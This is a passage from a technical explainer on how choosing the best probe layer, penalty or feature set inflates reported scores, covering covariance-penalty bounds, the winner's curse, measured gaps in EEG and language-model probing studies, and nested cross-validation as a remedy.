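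The same quantity has a version in degrees of freedom. Excess degrees of freedom are the degrees of freedom of the whole procedure minus the average number that the researcher would count for the winner. The optimism theorem applies to the whole procedure, so:

Excess optimism = 2σ² × (excess degrees of freedom)/n

### Searches with no signal

The simplest search has two candidates, such as a least-squares probe with and without one extra direction. Suppose the extra direction is useless. Let z be its estimated weight divided by the standard error, so that z is a standard normal variable. Adding the direction lowers the total squared training error by z²σ² and raises the penalty by 2σ². It therefore lowers Cp whenever z² is above 2, which happens 15.7% of the time.

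In those cases the direction contributes z² to the degrees of freedom, but Cp counts it as 1. The average shortfall is:

Excess degrees of freedom = E[(z² − 1) when z² > 2] = 2√2 φ(√2) ≈ 0.415

Here φ is the standard normal density. If the researcher instead searches every subset of p uncorrelated, useless directions, Cp applies the same rule to each one separately, and the shortfall grows to 0.415p. The excess optimism in total squared error is then 0.83pσ². Leo Breiman warned about this bias in 1992, and Tibshirani and Rosset quote his rough figure of 0.84pσ².

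With 1,000 sentences and 100 useless directions, the lowest Cp averages 0.974σ², but the Fixed-X error of the probe she picks averages 1.057σ². A probe with no directions would have an error of σ², so on average the search makes the predictions worse, even though the lowest Cp makes it look like a small improvement.

Choosing how many leading principal components to use causes much less inflation, because the candidates are nested, meaning that each contains all the smaller ones. To include a 40th component that looks predictive by chance, the researcher must also include the 39 before it, most of which raise the penalty by more than they lower the training error. Tibshirani and Rosset proved that, with no signal and normal noise, the excess degrees of freedom stay below 10 for any number of nested candidates.

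The true figure is lower still if the list starts with no components and adds one at a time. Cp then follows a random walk, and a standard identity for the maximum of a random walk gives:

Excess degrees of freedom = Σ k^(k/2) e^(−k)/Γ(k/2 + 1), summed over k = 1, …, p

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The first term is the 0.415 found above, and the sum levels off at about 1.6.

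| Search, with no signal | Excess degrees of freedom | Excess optimism for 1,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| One optional direction | 0.415 | 0.0008σ² |
| Leading components, any number | About 1.6 | 0.003σ² |
| All subsets of 100 directions | 41.5 | 0.083σ² |
| All subsets of 900 directions | 374 | 0.75σ² |

### Tuning a single shrinkage factor

A search over infinitely many candidates can also be almost harmless. Suppose the researcher fits least squares and divides all the fitted values by 1 + s, where s can be any number from zero upwards. Tibshirani and Rosset derived a formula for the value of s with the lowest covariance-penalty estimate. This tuned value changes smoothly with the labels, so they could apply Stein's formula to the whole procedure:

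Excess degrees of freedom = E[2s/(1 + s)]

Cases where the best s is infinite, so that the probe outputs only zeros, count as zero in the average. Since s/(1 + s) is below 1, the excess is at most 2, with or without a signal. With σ² = 0.4 and 1,000 sentences, the lowest estimate is too low by at most 4 × 0.4/1,000 = 0.0016. The tuned probe is nearly identical to the James–Stein estimator, a classical shrinkage method. With normal noise and at least five directions, the tuned probe has a lower expected error than plain least squares.

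Ridge regression looks similar but is harder to analyse, because it shrinks low-variance directions more than high-variance ones. The covariance-penalty estimate may then have two minima as λ varies. A tiny change in one label could change which one is lower and make the fitted values jump, but Stein's formula requires them to change continuously. Tibshirani and Rosset could settle the ridge case only when all directions have equal variance, where ridge divides every least-squares coefficient by the same factor.

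They also tuned soft-thresholding, which moves every value towards zero by the same amount and sets the small ones to exactly zero. The lasso does this when its features are uncorrelated. In their simulations, with up to 5,000 observations, the excess degrees of freedom seemed to keep growing with the number of observations instead of staying below 2. A researcher can therefore infer little about tuning a lasso probe from the limit for a shrinkage factor.

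### The missing term when there is a signal

A real probe search usually involves some signal. Tibshirani and Rosset gave an upper limit on the excess degrees of freedom for a search over any list of feature subsets. One version of the limit is 20 log K + 0.054 × (size of the largest subset), where K is the number of subsets and log is the natural logarithm.

Cauchois, Ali and Duchi (2021), in *A comment and erratum on "Excess Optimism"*, found that the derivation left out a term. Let μ be the vector of average labels, ε the noise and H the hat matrix of the candidate the researcher picks. Its fitted values are Hμ + Hε, so the excess degrees of freedom have two parts:

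E[ε·Hε/σ² − tr(H)] + E[ε·Hμ]/σ²

The original derivation included only the first part. For a candidate fixed in advance, the second part is zero because Hμ is a constant vector and the noise averages to zero. But when the noise affects which candidate is selected, H depends on ε, and the average need not be zero. With no signal, μ is zero, which makes the second part zero, so the results in the table above still hold. The limit of 2 for a shrinkage factor also holds, because it was proved differently.

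The missing term can be most of the total. Suppose the optional direction has a true weight of √2 standard errors. Cp tends to keep the direction when noise pushes its estimated weight further from zero, so among the kept cases the noise and the signal usually have the same sign. The excess degrees of freedom are then about 0.57, with 0.02 from the first part and 0.55 from the missing term. This total is close to the most that one optional direction can produce.

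#### The corrected bound

Cauchois and colleagues replaced the faulty limit with one that covers any finite list of linear methods. Let r* measure how far the best candidate's outputs are from the average labels:

r* = n × (lowest Fixed-X error − σ²)/σ²

If no hat matrix on the list can lengthen a vector, and r* is at least log K, then:

Excess degrees of freedom ≤ C × (√(r* log K) + log K)

C is a constant that doesn't depend on the data or the candidates, but the proof doesn't give its size. A cruder argument would put the size of the whole signal under the square root. Cauchois and colleagues could use the smaller quantity r* because a candidate much worse than the best one is very unlikely to win.

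### Which bound applies to which choice

Choosing how many leading components to keep at one layer is a nested search. If there is no signal, the researcher can use the limit of 10. If there is a signal, Tibshirani and Rosset's simplest limit for nested searches is √(2p) × p(p + 1), where p is the number of components. For 100 components, this is about 143,000 degrees of freedom, which is too large to be useful for a data set of 1,000 sentences, so she needs the corrected general bound here as well.

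The corrected bound applies to choosing the ridge penalty λ from a grid, because each value of λ gives a linear method whose hat matrix never lengthens a vector.

A ridge probe with a fixed λ is a linear method at any layer, so all 320 of the researcher's candidates can go on one list even though the layers are not nested. The activations at layer 12 are not a subset of those at layer 13, and a ridge probe on one layer isn't a restricted version of a probe on the other. The bound doesn't cover logistic or lasso probes, which have no fixed hat matrix.

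In the earlier ridge example, the lowest Fixed-X error was about 0.47 with σ² = 0.4, so r* is about 175. If that layer is the best of the 32, the quantity in brackets is about 38, since log 320 is about 5.8. The excess optimism is then at most C × 2 × 0.4 × 38/1,000, or about 0.03C. If C were 1, the lowest estimate would be too low by at most 0.03, about 6% of the error. If C were 10, the limit would be 0.3, which is too loose to be useful.

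The bound is more useful for showing how the risk grows with the number of candidates. With only the 10 penalties at one layer, the quantity in brackets would be about 22, so trying 32 times as many candidates raises the bound by about two thirds.

All these results describe Fixed-X error and assume that σ² is known. The limits also assume normal noise with the same variance at every sentence, which labels of +1 and −1 don't have. A researcher who needs a number instead of a limit can simulate the whole search with a bootstrap or score the candidates on held-out sentences.

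### Picking the layer with the highest held-out accuracy

Held-out accuracy is easier to analyse, because the probes are already fixed when the researcher scores them. The bias reverses direction, because she now picks the highest score, which tends to be too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same problem in decision analysis, where people choose the option with the highest estimated value.

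Suppose she has fitted one probe at each of the 32 layers, and every one of them would be right on exactly 80% of new sentences. She scores them all on 200 validation sentences. Each score has a standard error of:

√(0.8 × 0.2/200) = 0.028

The highest of 32 independent standard normal variables averages 2.07. If the scores were independent, the winning layer's accuracy would therefore average 0.80 + 2.07 × 0.028, or about 0.859, which is 0.059 above the true accuracy that all the layers share. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a similar figure for 30 options, about twice the standard deviation of the estimates. The normal approximation slightly overstates the inflation, because an accuracy of 80% has less room to rise than to fall, and the exact binomial figure is about 0.057.

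Picking the best score inflates AUROC in the same way. Uninformative probes tested on 100 sentences of each class have an AUROC standard deviation of 0.041, as found earlier, so the highest AUROC among 32 such probes would average about 0.585 if their scores were independent.

#### Correlated scores

The scores are not independent in practice, because all 32 probes face the same 200 sentences. If the set contains unusually easy sentences, every layer's score goes up together, which does not help one layer beat another. Only the part of the noise that differs between layers affects the choice. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, that part has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ) times the standard error, so:

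Inflation = m_K × √(1 − ρ) × standard error

Here m_K is the average maximum of K independent standard normal variables. With ρ = 0.9, the inflation for 32 layers falls from 0.059 to 0.019.

The researcher can estimate the correlation by counting disagreements. Let D be the share of sentences that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong. If both probes have the same true accuracy, the variance of the difference between their scores is D/n, and the formula becomes:

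Inflation = m_K × √(D/(2n))

Two probes with 80% accuracy disagree in this way on 32% of sentences if their errors are independent, but on only 3.2%, or about 6 of the 200, if their errors have a correlation of 0.9. Neighbouring layers usually make more similar errors than distant ones, so no single D fits every pair. If the scores are roughly normal and the layers equally accurate, the largest D between any two layers gives an upper limit on the inflation and the smallest gives a lower limit. With 200 sentences, the observed disagreement rates are rough estimates.

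Probes with different accuracies also have scores with different variances. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) covers independent scores with unequal variances, and its constants give an upper bound on the bias before anyone collects data.

#### More candidates and more sentences

The table applies the formula to probes that are all 80% accurate.

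| Candidates | m_K | 200 sentences, independent | 200 sentences, ρ = 0.9 | 2,000 sentences, independent | 2,000 sentences, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.044 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.059 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.006 |
| 320 | 2.90 | 0.082 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.008 |

The two middle columns of results are identical because a correlation of 0.9 and a tenfold increase in sentences each divide the inflation by √10. The number of candidates matters less. Going from 32 layers to 320 combinations of layer and penalty raises the inflation by 40% if the correlation stays the same. In practice the correlation would probably rise, because probes at the same layer with similar penalties make almost the same predictions.

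*A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) helps explain why more sentences reduce the inflation. It splits the expected maximum into one contribution per sentence, which is the expected gain from choosing the leader after seeing that sentence instead of before. When all the probes are equally accurate, a sentence can contribute only if two or more probes are tied for the lead when it arrives, because if one probe is already ahead, the next sentence can at most let another catch up.

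As the number of test sentences grows, the layers' counts of correct answers spread out, and ties for first place become rarer. With 32 independent layers, the best one gets about 12 extra correct answers by luck on 200 sentences and about 37 on 2,000. The number of extra answers grows more slowly than the number of sentences, so the inflation in accuracy falls from about 6 percentage points to about 2.

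### Near-ties and clear winners

For a given amount of noise, picking the best score inflates it most when the layers are equally accurate. If one layer is much better than the rest, it gets picked regardless of the noise, so its score is almost unbiased.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, study this inflation in A/B tests, where a company tries several versions of something and keeps the one with the best results. They distinguish selection optimism, which is the winning score minus the true value of the chosen option, from the winning score minus the true value of the best option. Selection optimism is larger by the regret, the amount lost by not choosing the best option.

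For two probes with normal scores, both parts have simple formulas. Let Δ be the true difference in accuracy and τ the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Then:

Selection optimism = τ φ(Δ/τ)

Expected regret = Δ Φ(−Δ/τ)

With 200 sentences and independent scores, τ is about 0.04. The selection optimism is 0.016 if the probes are equally accurate, 0.010 if one is better by 4 percentage points, and 0.002 if it is better by 8. The regret is zero if the probes are equally accurate, and small if the gap is wide, because the researcher then rarely picks the worse probe. It is highest, at 0.007, when the gap is about 3 points.

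With 32 layers, a lead has to be larger to be safe. Suppose that 31 layers have a true accuracy of 80% and one is better. With 200 sentences and independent, normally distributed scores, numerical integration gives:

| True accuracy of the best layer | Chance of picking it | Average winning score | Average true accuracy of the pick | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (no better) | – | 0.859 | 0.800 | 0.059 |
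| 85% | 39% | 0.866 | 0.820 | 0.047 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.901 | 0.895 | 0.006 |

A layer that is 5 points better than all the others usually doesn't get the highest score, because the best score among the other 31 averages nearly 86% by chance. The winning score is close to what it would have been if all the layers were equally good, so the researcher could easily report the wrong layer as the place where the model represents grammaticality. With a lead of 10 points, the inflation almost disappears. With 2,000 sentences, a lead of 5 points would be enough to bring the inflation below 0.001.

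Berman and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated experiments with 20 to 100 participants. The bias was largest with small samples, noisy outcomes and nearly equal options. When the options were far apart, the uncorrected score was often the most accurate estimate, because corrections added noise without removing much bias. Smith and Winkler had also reported that the bias shrinks as the true values get further apart. They later found an error in the simulation behind their figures, but the pattern remained in the corrected results (Smith and Winkler, 2007, *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*).

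Subtracting a fixed amount from every winning score is therefore a poor correction. Subtracting 0.059 would give the right result on average if all 32 layers were equally accurate. But if one layer were truly 10 points better, it would lower the average winning score from 0.901 to 0.842, even though the selected probes would have an average true accuracy of 0.895.

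## How large the inflation is in published probe studies

For 32 equally accurate layers and 200 validation sentences, the formulas give an inflation of about 0.02 to 0.06, depending on how strongly the layers' scores are correlated. Two 2026 studies measured a similar quantity on real networks by comparing the highest test score of any layer with the test score of a layer chosen on other data.

### Six models of brain recordings

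Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, probed five public networks and one of their own, all built for electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. They probed each network at several stages between input and output (twelve in their own). At each stage, they averaged the activations over tokens and fitted a logistic probe with a fixed penalty, so the stage was the only thing they chose by score.

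They also probed untrained copies of the networks with random weights, and used three data sets, which makes 6 × 2 × 3 = 36 comparisons. In each one, they picked the stage with the highest validation score and calculated:

Gap = highest test score at any stage − test score of the validation-chosen stage

The gap averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191. The averages for each data set show where the large gaps come from. A window is five seconds of recording, and scores are AUROC except for BCI IV 2a, which uses accuracy.

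| Data set | Task | Validation windows | Test windows | People in the test set | Mean gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APAVA | Alzheimer's disease or healthy | 157 | 159 | 4 | 0.075 | 0.191 |
| BCI IV 2a | Which of four movements a person imagines | 1,152 | 1,152 | 2 | 0.016 | 0.042 |
| Lee2019 | Which of two movements a person imagines | 520 | 2,600 | Same people as in training | 0.011 | 0.041 |

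APAVA accounts for about three quarters of the total. The median gap over all 36 comparisons is 0.017, half the mean, and the gap is zero in ten of them.

The number of people probably matters more for APAVA than the number of windows. A person's diagnosis is the same in every window, so the test set has only four independent labels. Suppose two of the four people have the disease and all four contribute the same number of windows. The AUROC then averages over four pairs of people, and a stage that ranks one pair backwards scores 0.75 even if it ranks the other three perfectly. BCI IV 2a has only two people in its test set, but each imagined all the movements many times, so its labels vary within a person.

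#### Inner stages against the output

Researchers often scan layers to find out whether an inner layer carries more information about a label than the output does. If they choose the layer with the highest test score, the answer will almost always be yes, because the output is one of the candidates and the highest score can't be below the output's score.

In 9 of the 36 comparisons, the inner stage that Jeon and colleagues chose on test data beat the output, but the stage they chose on validation data scored more than 0.01 below the output. Five of these nine comparisons were on APAVA. In 11 others, an inner stage chosen on validation data still beat the output by more than 0.01. In the remaining 16, the stage chosen on validation data scored within 0.01 of the output.

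The largest surviving lead was 0.202, for the team's own network on Lee2019, where an early stage reached an AUROC of about 0.71 and the output reached about 0.51. The untrained copy of the network had a lead of 0.183, so most of this lead comes from the design of the early stages rather than training.

The choice of stage could also change which models beat a simple baseline. On APAVA, the baseline was a probe fitted to the signal's power in five frequency bands, and its AUROC was 0.951 to 0.985, depending on how each model's input was prepared. Two of the trained networks, LUNA and LaBraM, scored 0.991 and 0.989 at the stage with the highest test score, but about 0.93 and 0.81 at the stage chosen on validation data. On the two imagined-movement data sets, even the peak scores were below the baseline, so inflation could not have changed the conclusion there.

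Jeon and colleagues call the study exploratory because they saw their first results before deciding to choose on validation data. The mean gap is also about as large as the noise from the untrained networks' random weights. Drawing new weights changed the score by 0.030 on average, although some of that change may come from choosing a different stage.

### What the gap measures

The gap combines the inflation of the peak with the loss from choosing a worse stage, and the two can differ widely in size. For LuMamba, another of the trained networks, the highest test score on APAVA was only 0.006 above the output's, but the stage chosen on the validation data was an early one that scored 0.139 below the output. Almost all of the 0.145 gap therefore comes from the chosen stage's low score. For LaBraM, the peak was 0.068 above the output and the chosen stage was 0.113 below it, which gives a gap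 of 0.181.

Across the twelve APAVA comparisons, choosing a stage by validation score gave a score 0.011 lower on average than always using the output. The validation scores were also too close to give a stable choice. For LUNA, near-ties resulted in different stages being chosen in two runs, and the trained network's lead over its untrained copy was 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in the other.

To separate the two parts, let T be a stage's test score and a its true performance. Let t be the stage with the highest test score and v the stage chosen on validation data. If the test set is independent of the validation set, T_v equals a_v on average, so:

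E[T_t − T_v] = E[T_t − a_t] + E[a_t − a_v]

E[T_t − a_t] is selection optimism, and E[a_t − a_v] is the expected difference in true performance between the two chosen stages. If the validation and test sets are equally large and come from the same distribution, both choices are equally good on average, so the gap is an unbiased estimate of selection optimism. A smaller validation set usually leads to a worse choice, so the gap overestimates selection optimism, while a larger one usually leads to an underestimate.

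For example, suppose that one of two probes is better by 4 percentage points, and that the researcher has 200 test sentences and independent scores. The normal formulas for two probes give:

| Validation sentences | True accuracy lost by choosing on them | Average gap | Selection optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| 200 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.003 | 0.010 |

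The mean gap of 0.011 on Lee2019 probably overestimates inflation, because the validation set is a fifth of the size of the test set. For APAVA and BCI IV 2a, the two sets are about the same size but contain different people. Their mean gaps are fair estimates only if the two groups are alike, which is hard to rely on with so few people. All twelve APAVA comparisons also use the same split, so averaging over them does not remove the effect of which people happened to be in which set.

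The gap measures how much higher a reported score would have been if the researcher had used the test data to choose the stage, but not how much of that difference is exaggeration.

### Sixteen language models and eleven character tasks

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, measured a similar gap in 16 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their probes predicted facts about a word's spelling, such as its last letter or how often a given letter occurs, in eleven tasks of about 800 examples each. They fitted logistic probes at 12 evenly spaced layers, using three folds with all examples of a word in the same fold.

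For each test fold, they chose the layer with the best average accuracy on the other two folds, then averaged the three test accuracies. Averaged over the models, the highest single-layer accuracy exceeded this figure by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task.

They checked because their main claim was that some of this information grows with model size, and their preliminary runs had tested every fourth layer and reported the best. That gives a 20-layer model 5 candidates and a 40-layer model 10, which raises the expected inflation of the best score from about 1.2 to 1.5 standard errors. Reporting the best layer could therefore have created a trend with size where none existed. They decided in advance to revise the preliminary results if the mean gap exceeded 0.03 and its correlation with depth exceeded 0.5, but neither threshold was exceeded.

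Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of layer was not fully independent of the test fold. The probes used to choose the layer were scored on the other two folds, but their training data included the test fold.

### Why the two studies differ

Comparing the largest figures, 0.191 for EEG and 0.019 for the character tasks, exaggerates the difference, because the first is the largest of 36 single comparisons and the second is the largest of eleven averages over 16 models. When the EEG results are also averaged, BCI IV 2a (0.016) and Lee2019 (0.011) fall within the range of the character tasks, and only APAVA falls outside it.

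Neither study gives the correlation between layers' scores, so any explanation is partly inference. The number of candidates is unlikely to matter much, because the expected maximum score grows slowly with that number and both studies tried roughly a dozen layers in at least some networks. The size of the test set probably matters more. If 12 layers were equally good and their scores independent, picking the best would inflate the reported score by 1.63 standard errors on average. The table uses typical scores for each data set and treats every window or example as independent.

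| Data | Expected inflation for 12 independent, equally good layers | Measured mean gap |
|---|---|---|
| APAVA, AUROC near 0.9 | 0.041 | 0.075 |
| BCI IV 2a, accuracy near 0.3 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| Lee2019, AUROC near 0.55 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| Character tasks, accuracy of 0.75 to 0.95 | 0.013 to 0.025 | 0.001 to 0.019 |

The gaps are smaller than the expected figures for the two imagined-movement data sets, and usually smaller for the character tasks. Positive correlation between layers or differences in their true accuracy would explain this. Layers clearly differ on the character tasks, where accuracy rises near the start of the network and again past the middle, especially in larger models. A layer far from these peaks is unlikely to be selected by chance. On the first-letter task, the probes were also right more than 99% of the time, which leaves almost no room for inflation.

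The APAVA gap is nearly twice the expected figure, possibly because four people provide much less information than 159 independent windows would. The best stage may also have differed between the people in the validation set and those in the test set.

### The best layer against the last one

Hai and Li also compared probes for gender, race, religion and age group across all 12 layers of both GPT-2 Small and BERT-base. When 30% of 300 sentences mentioned the attribute, the best layer's AUROC was 0.009 to 0.060 higher than the last layer's across the eight combinations of model and attribute. The last layer was never the best, and in five combinations the best was layer 1 or 2. Hai and Li therefore advise researchers to avoid the last layer and scan the others for each model.

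They seem to have picked the best layer by the same cross-validated scores that they report, so luck contributes to these gains. With 300 sentences, the AUROC of an uninformative probe has a standard deviation of about 0.033. If all 12 layers were equally good, the best score would exceed the last layer's by about 0.054 on average if the scores were independent, or 0.017 if they had a correlation of 0.9. The smallest gains are therefore weak evidence that the last layer is worse. The gain of 0.060 probably reflects a real difference if the layers' scores are highly correlated, but luck alone could easily produce it if they are independent.

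The last layer never came first, which is also unsurprising. If each of the 12 layers were equally likely to come first, the last layer would miss out in all eight combinations with probability (11/12)⁸, or about 50%. The early layers' success is better evidence against that assumption, under which layers 1 and 2 would together take five or more of the eight first places only about 0.5% of the time. That figure treats the eight results as independent, but four come from each model and all use similar sentence templates.

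### Averaging over the data sets where a probe succeeds

A researcher can also raise a reported score by choosing which data sets to average over. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) fitted difference-in-means probes to the final layer of 25 language models. They did not search over layers, so layer selection did not inflate their scores, although another layer might have done better.

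In their first experiment, they fitted each probe to 1,600 sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, and repeated this with 100 random samples. They tested the probes on 67 English data sets of 2,000 sentences, each built around one grammatical contrast. They called a probe successful on a data set if its mean accuracy was significantly higher than that of probes fitted to shuffled labels, and by at least 5 percentage points.

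Li and Kim report average accuracy both over all 67 data sets and over only the successful ones. They judged success by the same accuracies they then averaged, so the average over successes can hardly be below 55%, however weak the model. The two averages can differ widely. Every model except the smallest succeeded on at least 27 data sets, and accuracy on the unsuccessful ones was around 50%. A model that averaged 65% on 27 successful data sets and 50% on the other 40 would average 56% overall.

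Most of that difference comes from leaving out the contrasts that the probe cannot detect, and little from luck. With 2,000 independent test sentences, measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so a probe with a true accuracy of 50% would almost never reach the 55% cut-off. Luck matters only for probes whose true accuracy is near the cut-off. A probe with a true accuracy of 54% would reach 55% about 18% of the time, and its measured accuracy would average 55.6% in those cases.

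The filter also makes models harder to compare. Pythia-14m succeeded on 9 data sets and Qwen3-14B on 63, so Pythia-14m's average covers only the contrasts it handled best, while Qwen3-14B's covers almost all of them. This probably makes the two models look more alike than they are.

Li and Kim kept the five models with the strongest English results for an experiment on other languages. The successful probes averaged 66.6% in English and 61.4% in the other languages. Choosing the models by their English results may have raised the English average more than the average for the other languages, which would explain part of the difference.

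Looking only at probes that succeeded can also exaggerate an effect. Li and Kim tested whether their probes still worked on implausible sentences. Probes that succeeded on a plausible data set also succeeded on the matching implausible one 90.2% of the time. Some probes near the cut-off pass one test by luck and fail the next, so this rate would be below 100% even if plausibility made no difference. The average drop in accuracy, 1.06 percentage points, is a better measure because it includes the probes that failed.

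## Reporting a score that selection has not inflated

Jeon and colleagues chose each stage on validation data, so selection did not inflate their scores, but their Alzheimer's test set contained only four people. A researcher therefore has to decide what data to hold out before deciding how to choose a probe. Nested cross-validation and the corrections for selection all depend on that split.

### Splitting by the unit that repeats

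Sentences in probing data sets often share a template, source text or speaker, so a random split often leaks information from the training set to the test set.

Suppose the researcher's 1,000 sentences form 500 pairs, with nearly the same wording within each pair, and that a sentence's activation identifies its pair but carries no information about its label. For simplicity, let both sentences in a pair have the same activation, with length 1, and let activations from different pairs be at right angles. With balanced classes, a difference-in-means probe has weights proportional to Σ yᵢxᵢ over the training sentences. For a test sentence, every term in this sum contributes zero except its partner's, so the sign of the output is the partner's label. If the partner is not in the training set, the output is zero and the probe's prediction is no better than chance.

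A random split into 800 training and 200 test sentences puts a test sentence's partner in the training set about 80% of the time. If the partners are paraphrases with the same label, the probe's accuracy is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%. If they are a sentence and its shuffled copy, they have opposite labels and the accuracy is 10%. Accuracy on new pairs would be 50% in both cases, so a leak can lower a score as well as raise it.

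The remedy is to keep each group entirely within the training, validation or test set, as Jung and colleagues did with stories. How to define a group depends on the claim. A random split is fine for a claim about new sentences from the same templates, but a claim about grammaticality in general requires testing on new templates.

Some data sets repeat both verbs and templates. If the 1,000 sentences combine 20 verbs with 50 templates, grouping by template still leaves every verb in both the training and test sets. To test on new verbs in new templates, the researcher could hold out 4 verbs and 10 templates. That leaves 16 × 40 = 640 sentences for training and 4 × 10 = 40 for testing, and she has to discard the other 320.

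Test sentences from the same group also provide less information than the same number of independent sentences. Suppose a test set has 10 sentences from each of 20 templates, and the probe's correctness has a correlation of 0.3 between sentences from the same template. The 200 sentences then provide as much information as 200/(1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 54 independent ones. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 5.4 percentage points instead of 2.8.

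### A single untouched test set

If labels are plentiful, the best and simplest method is to use a test set only once, after the researcher has made all her choices. If she changes the probe after seeing the result and tests again, she is using the test set as a second validation set.

A precise test score requires many labeled sentences. At 80% accuracy, 200 independent test sentences give a 95% interval of about ±5.5 percentage points. Narrowing that to ±2 points takes about 1,540 sentences, more than she has. Holding out test sentences also leaves fewer for fitting. She can refit the probe on all 1,000 sentences for later use, keeping the chosen layer and penalty, but the test score then describes a probe fitted on fewer sentences, which is usually slightly worse.

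### Nested cross-validation for 320 candidates

With 1,000 labels, nested cross-validation makes better use of the data. Varma and Simon proposed it in 2006 for estimating the error of a tuned classifier. It tests every sentence once, on a probe that the sentence helped neither to fit nor to choose. For 32 layers and 10 penalties, the steps are:

1. Divide the 1,000 sentences into five outer folds, keeping related sentences together.
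2. Set aside one outer fold of 200 sentences and divide the other 800 into five inner folds, again keeping related sentences together.
3. Fit all 320 candidates on four inner folds (640 sentences) and score them on the fifth. Doing this for each inner fold takes 5 × 320 = 1,600 fits.
4. Pick the layer and penalty with the best average inner score.
5. Refit that combination on all 800 sentences and score it on the outer fold.
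6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other four outer folds, then average the five outer scores.

This takes 5 × 1,601 = 8,005 fits. To get a probe for later use, the researcher then runs ordinary five-fold cross-validation on all 1,000 sentences and refits the best-scoring probe, which takes another 1,601 fits. The total is 9,606 fits, six times as many as ordinary cross-validation alone.

Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2009), in *A Bias Correction for the Minimum Error Rate in Cross-Validation*, considered nesting impractical when cross-validation takes a lot of computation. For linear probes, nesting usually takes little computation compared with computing the activations, and ridge regression reduces it further. If the sentences are unrelated, she can replace the inner folds with GCV, which needs one decomposition per layer each time she selects a probe, or 5 × 32 + 32 = 192 in all.

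The winning layer may differ across outer folds, for example 14, 15, 14, 22 and 15. The nested score measures the whole procedure of searching 320 candidates and using the winner, not layer 14 in particular, so she should also report the layer chosen in each fold. If these layers are scattered, the data do not support a claim about where the model represents grammaticality.

### Choosing features outside the folds

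Cross-validation prevents a choice from inflating the score only if the researcher repeats that choice inside each fold. A common mistake is to choose features using all the labels and then cross-validate a probe on the chosen features.

McLachlan, Chevelu and Zhu (2008), in *Correcting for selection bias via cross-validation in the classification of microarray data*, measured the effect using data on tumours from 78 breast cancer patients. They used the activity of 5,422 genes to predict whether the cancer would spread within five years, as it did in 34 patients. Their classifier was a linear support vector machine, which places the boundary where the gap between the classes is widest. They repeatedly dropped about half of the genes, those with the smallest weights, and refitted the classifier.

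They calculated the internal error rate by selecting genes once, using all 78 patients, and then running ten-fold cross-validation. For the external rate, they repeated the selection from all 5,422 genes in every fold.

| Genes kept | Internal error | External error |
|---|---|---|
| 5,422 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 1,024 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 256 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 64 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

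With 64 genes, the internal rate implies about 8 mistakes and the external rate about 26. Predicting a good outcome for everyone would make 34 mistakes. The two rates agree when the classifier uses every gene, because no genes are being selected.

The external error of 0.29 is slightly too low as an estimate for the best classifier, because it is the lowest of 14 values computed for different numbers of genes. McLachlan and colleagues recommend correcting for this choice with a second layer of cross-validation, which amounts to nested cross-validation. With 78 patients, the standard error is about 0.05, so the error rates for most of these gene counts can barely be told apart.

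The same mistake can make a probe appear to predict random labels. Suppose the researcher labels her 1,000 sentences by coin toss and keeps the 50 of 4,096 dimensions that correlate best with the labels. If the dimensions are independent and normally distributed, the chosen correlations average about 0.09 in absolute value. They reflect chance patterns in all 1,000 sentences, including the ones she later holds out. A difference-in-means probe on those 50 dimensions would score about 71% in five-fold cross-validation, compared with 50% if she chose the dimensions again in each fold using only the training sentences.

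Choosing the layer outside the folds is the same error, but it inflates the score less because there are only 32 layers to choose from. External selection, which repeats the choice within each fold, also shows how stable that choice is. McLachlan and colleagues suggest using the variation in selected genes between folds to identify promising genes, and a researcher could do the same with activation dimensions.

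### Correcting the winning score without new labels

If nested cross-validation takes too much compute, or a researcher has only the saved scores from an earlier search, she can estimate the inflation from how the ranking of candidates changes between folds.

#### The estimate from fold curves

Let e_k(s) be the error of candidate s in fold k. Let ŝ be the candidate with the lowest average error over all K folds, and let ŝ_k be the best candidate in fold k alone. Tibshirani and Tibshirani estimate the inflation as:

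Estimated inflation = (1/K) Σ [e_k(ŝ) − e_k(ŝ_k)]

They add this to the lowest cross-validation error. Suppose three layers have these error rates in five folds:

| Layer | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Fold 4 | Fold 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 18% | 22% | 20% | 17% | 23% | 20% |
| 16 | 20% | 17% | 19% | 21% | 18% | 19% |
| 20 | 22% | 20% | 16% | 24% | 23% | 21% |

Layer 16 has the lowest overall error, 19%. Its error exceeds the lowest error in each fold by 2, 0, 3, 4 and 0 points, which average 1.8. Adding this average to 19% gives a corrected error of 20.8%.

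Tibshirani and Tibshirani used real data on 4,718 genes to distinguish tumours from healthy tissue. They divided 128 samples into training and test halves and chose the number of genes by ten-fold cross-validation. The lowest cross-validation error was 4.7%, the corrected error was 7.4%, and the test error was 8%. Over 100 random divisions, the corrected error averaged 7.3% and the test error 7.8%.

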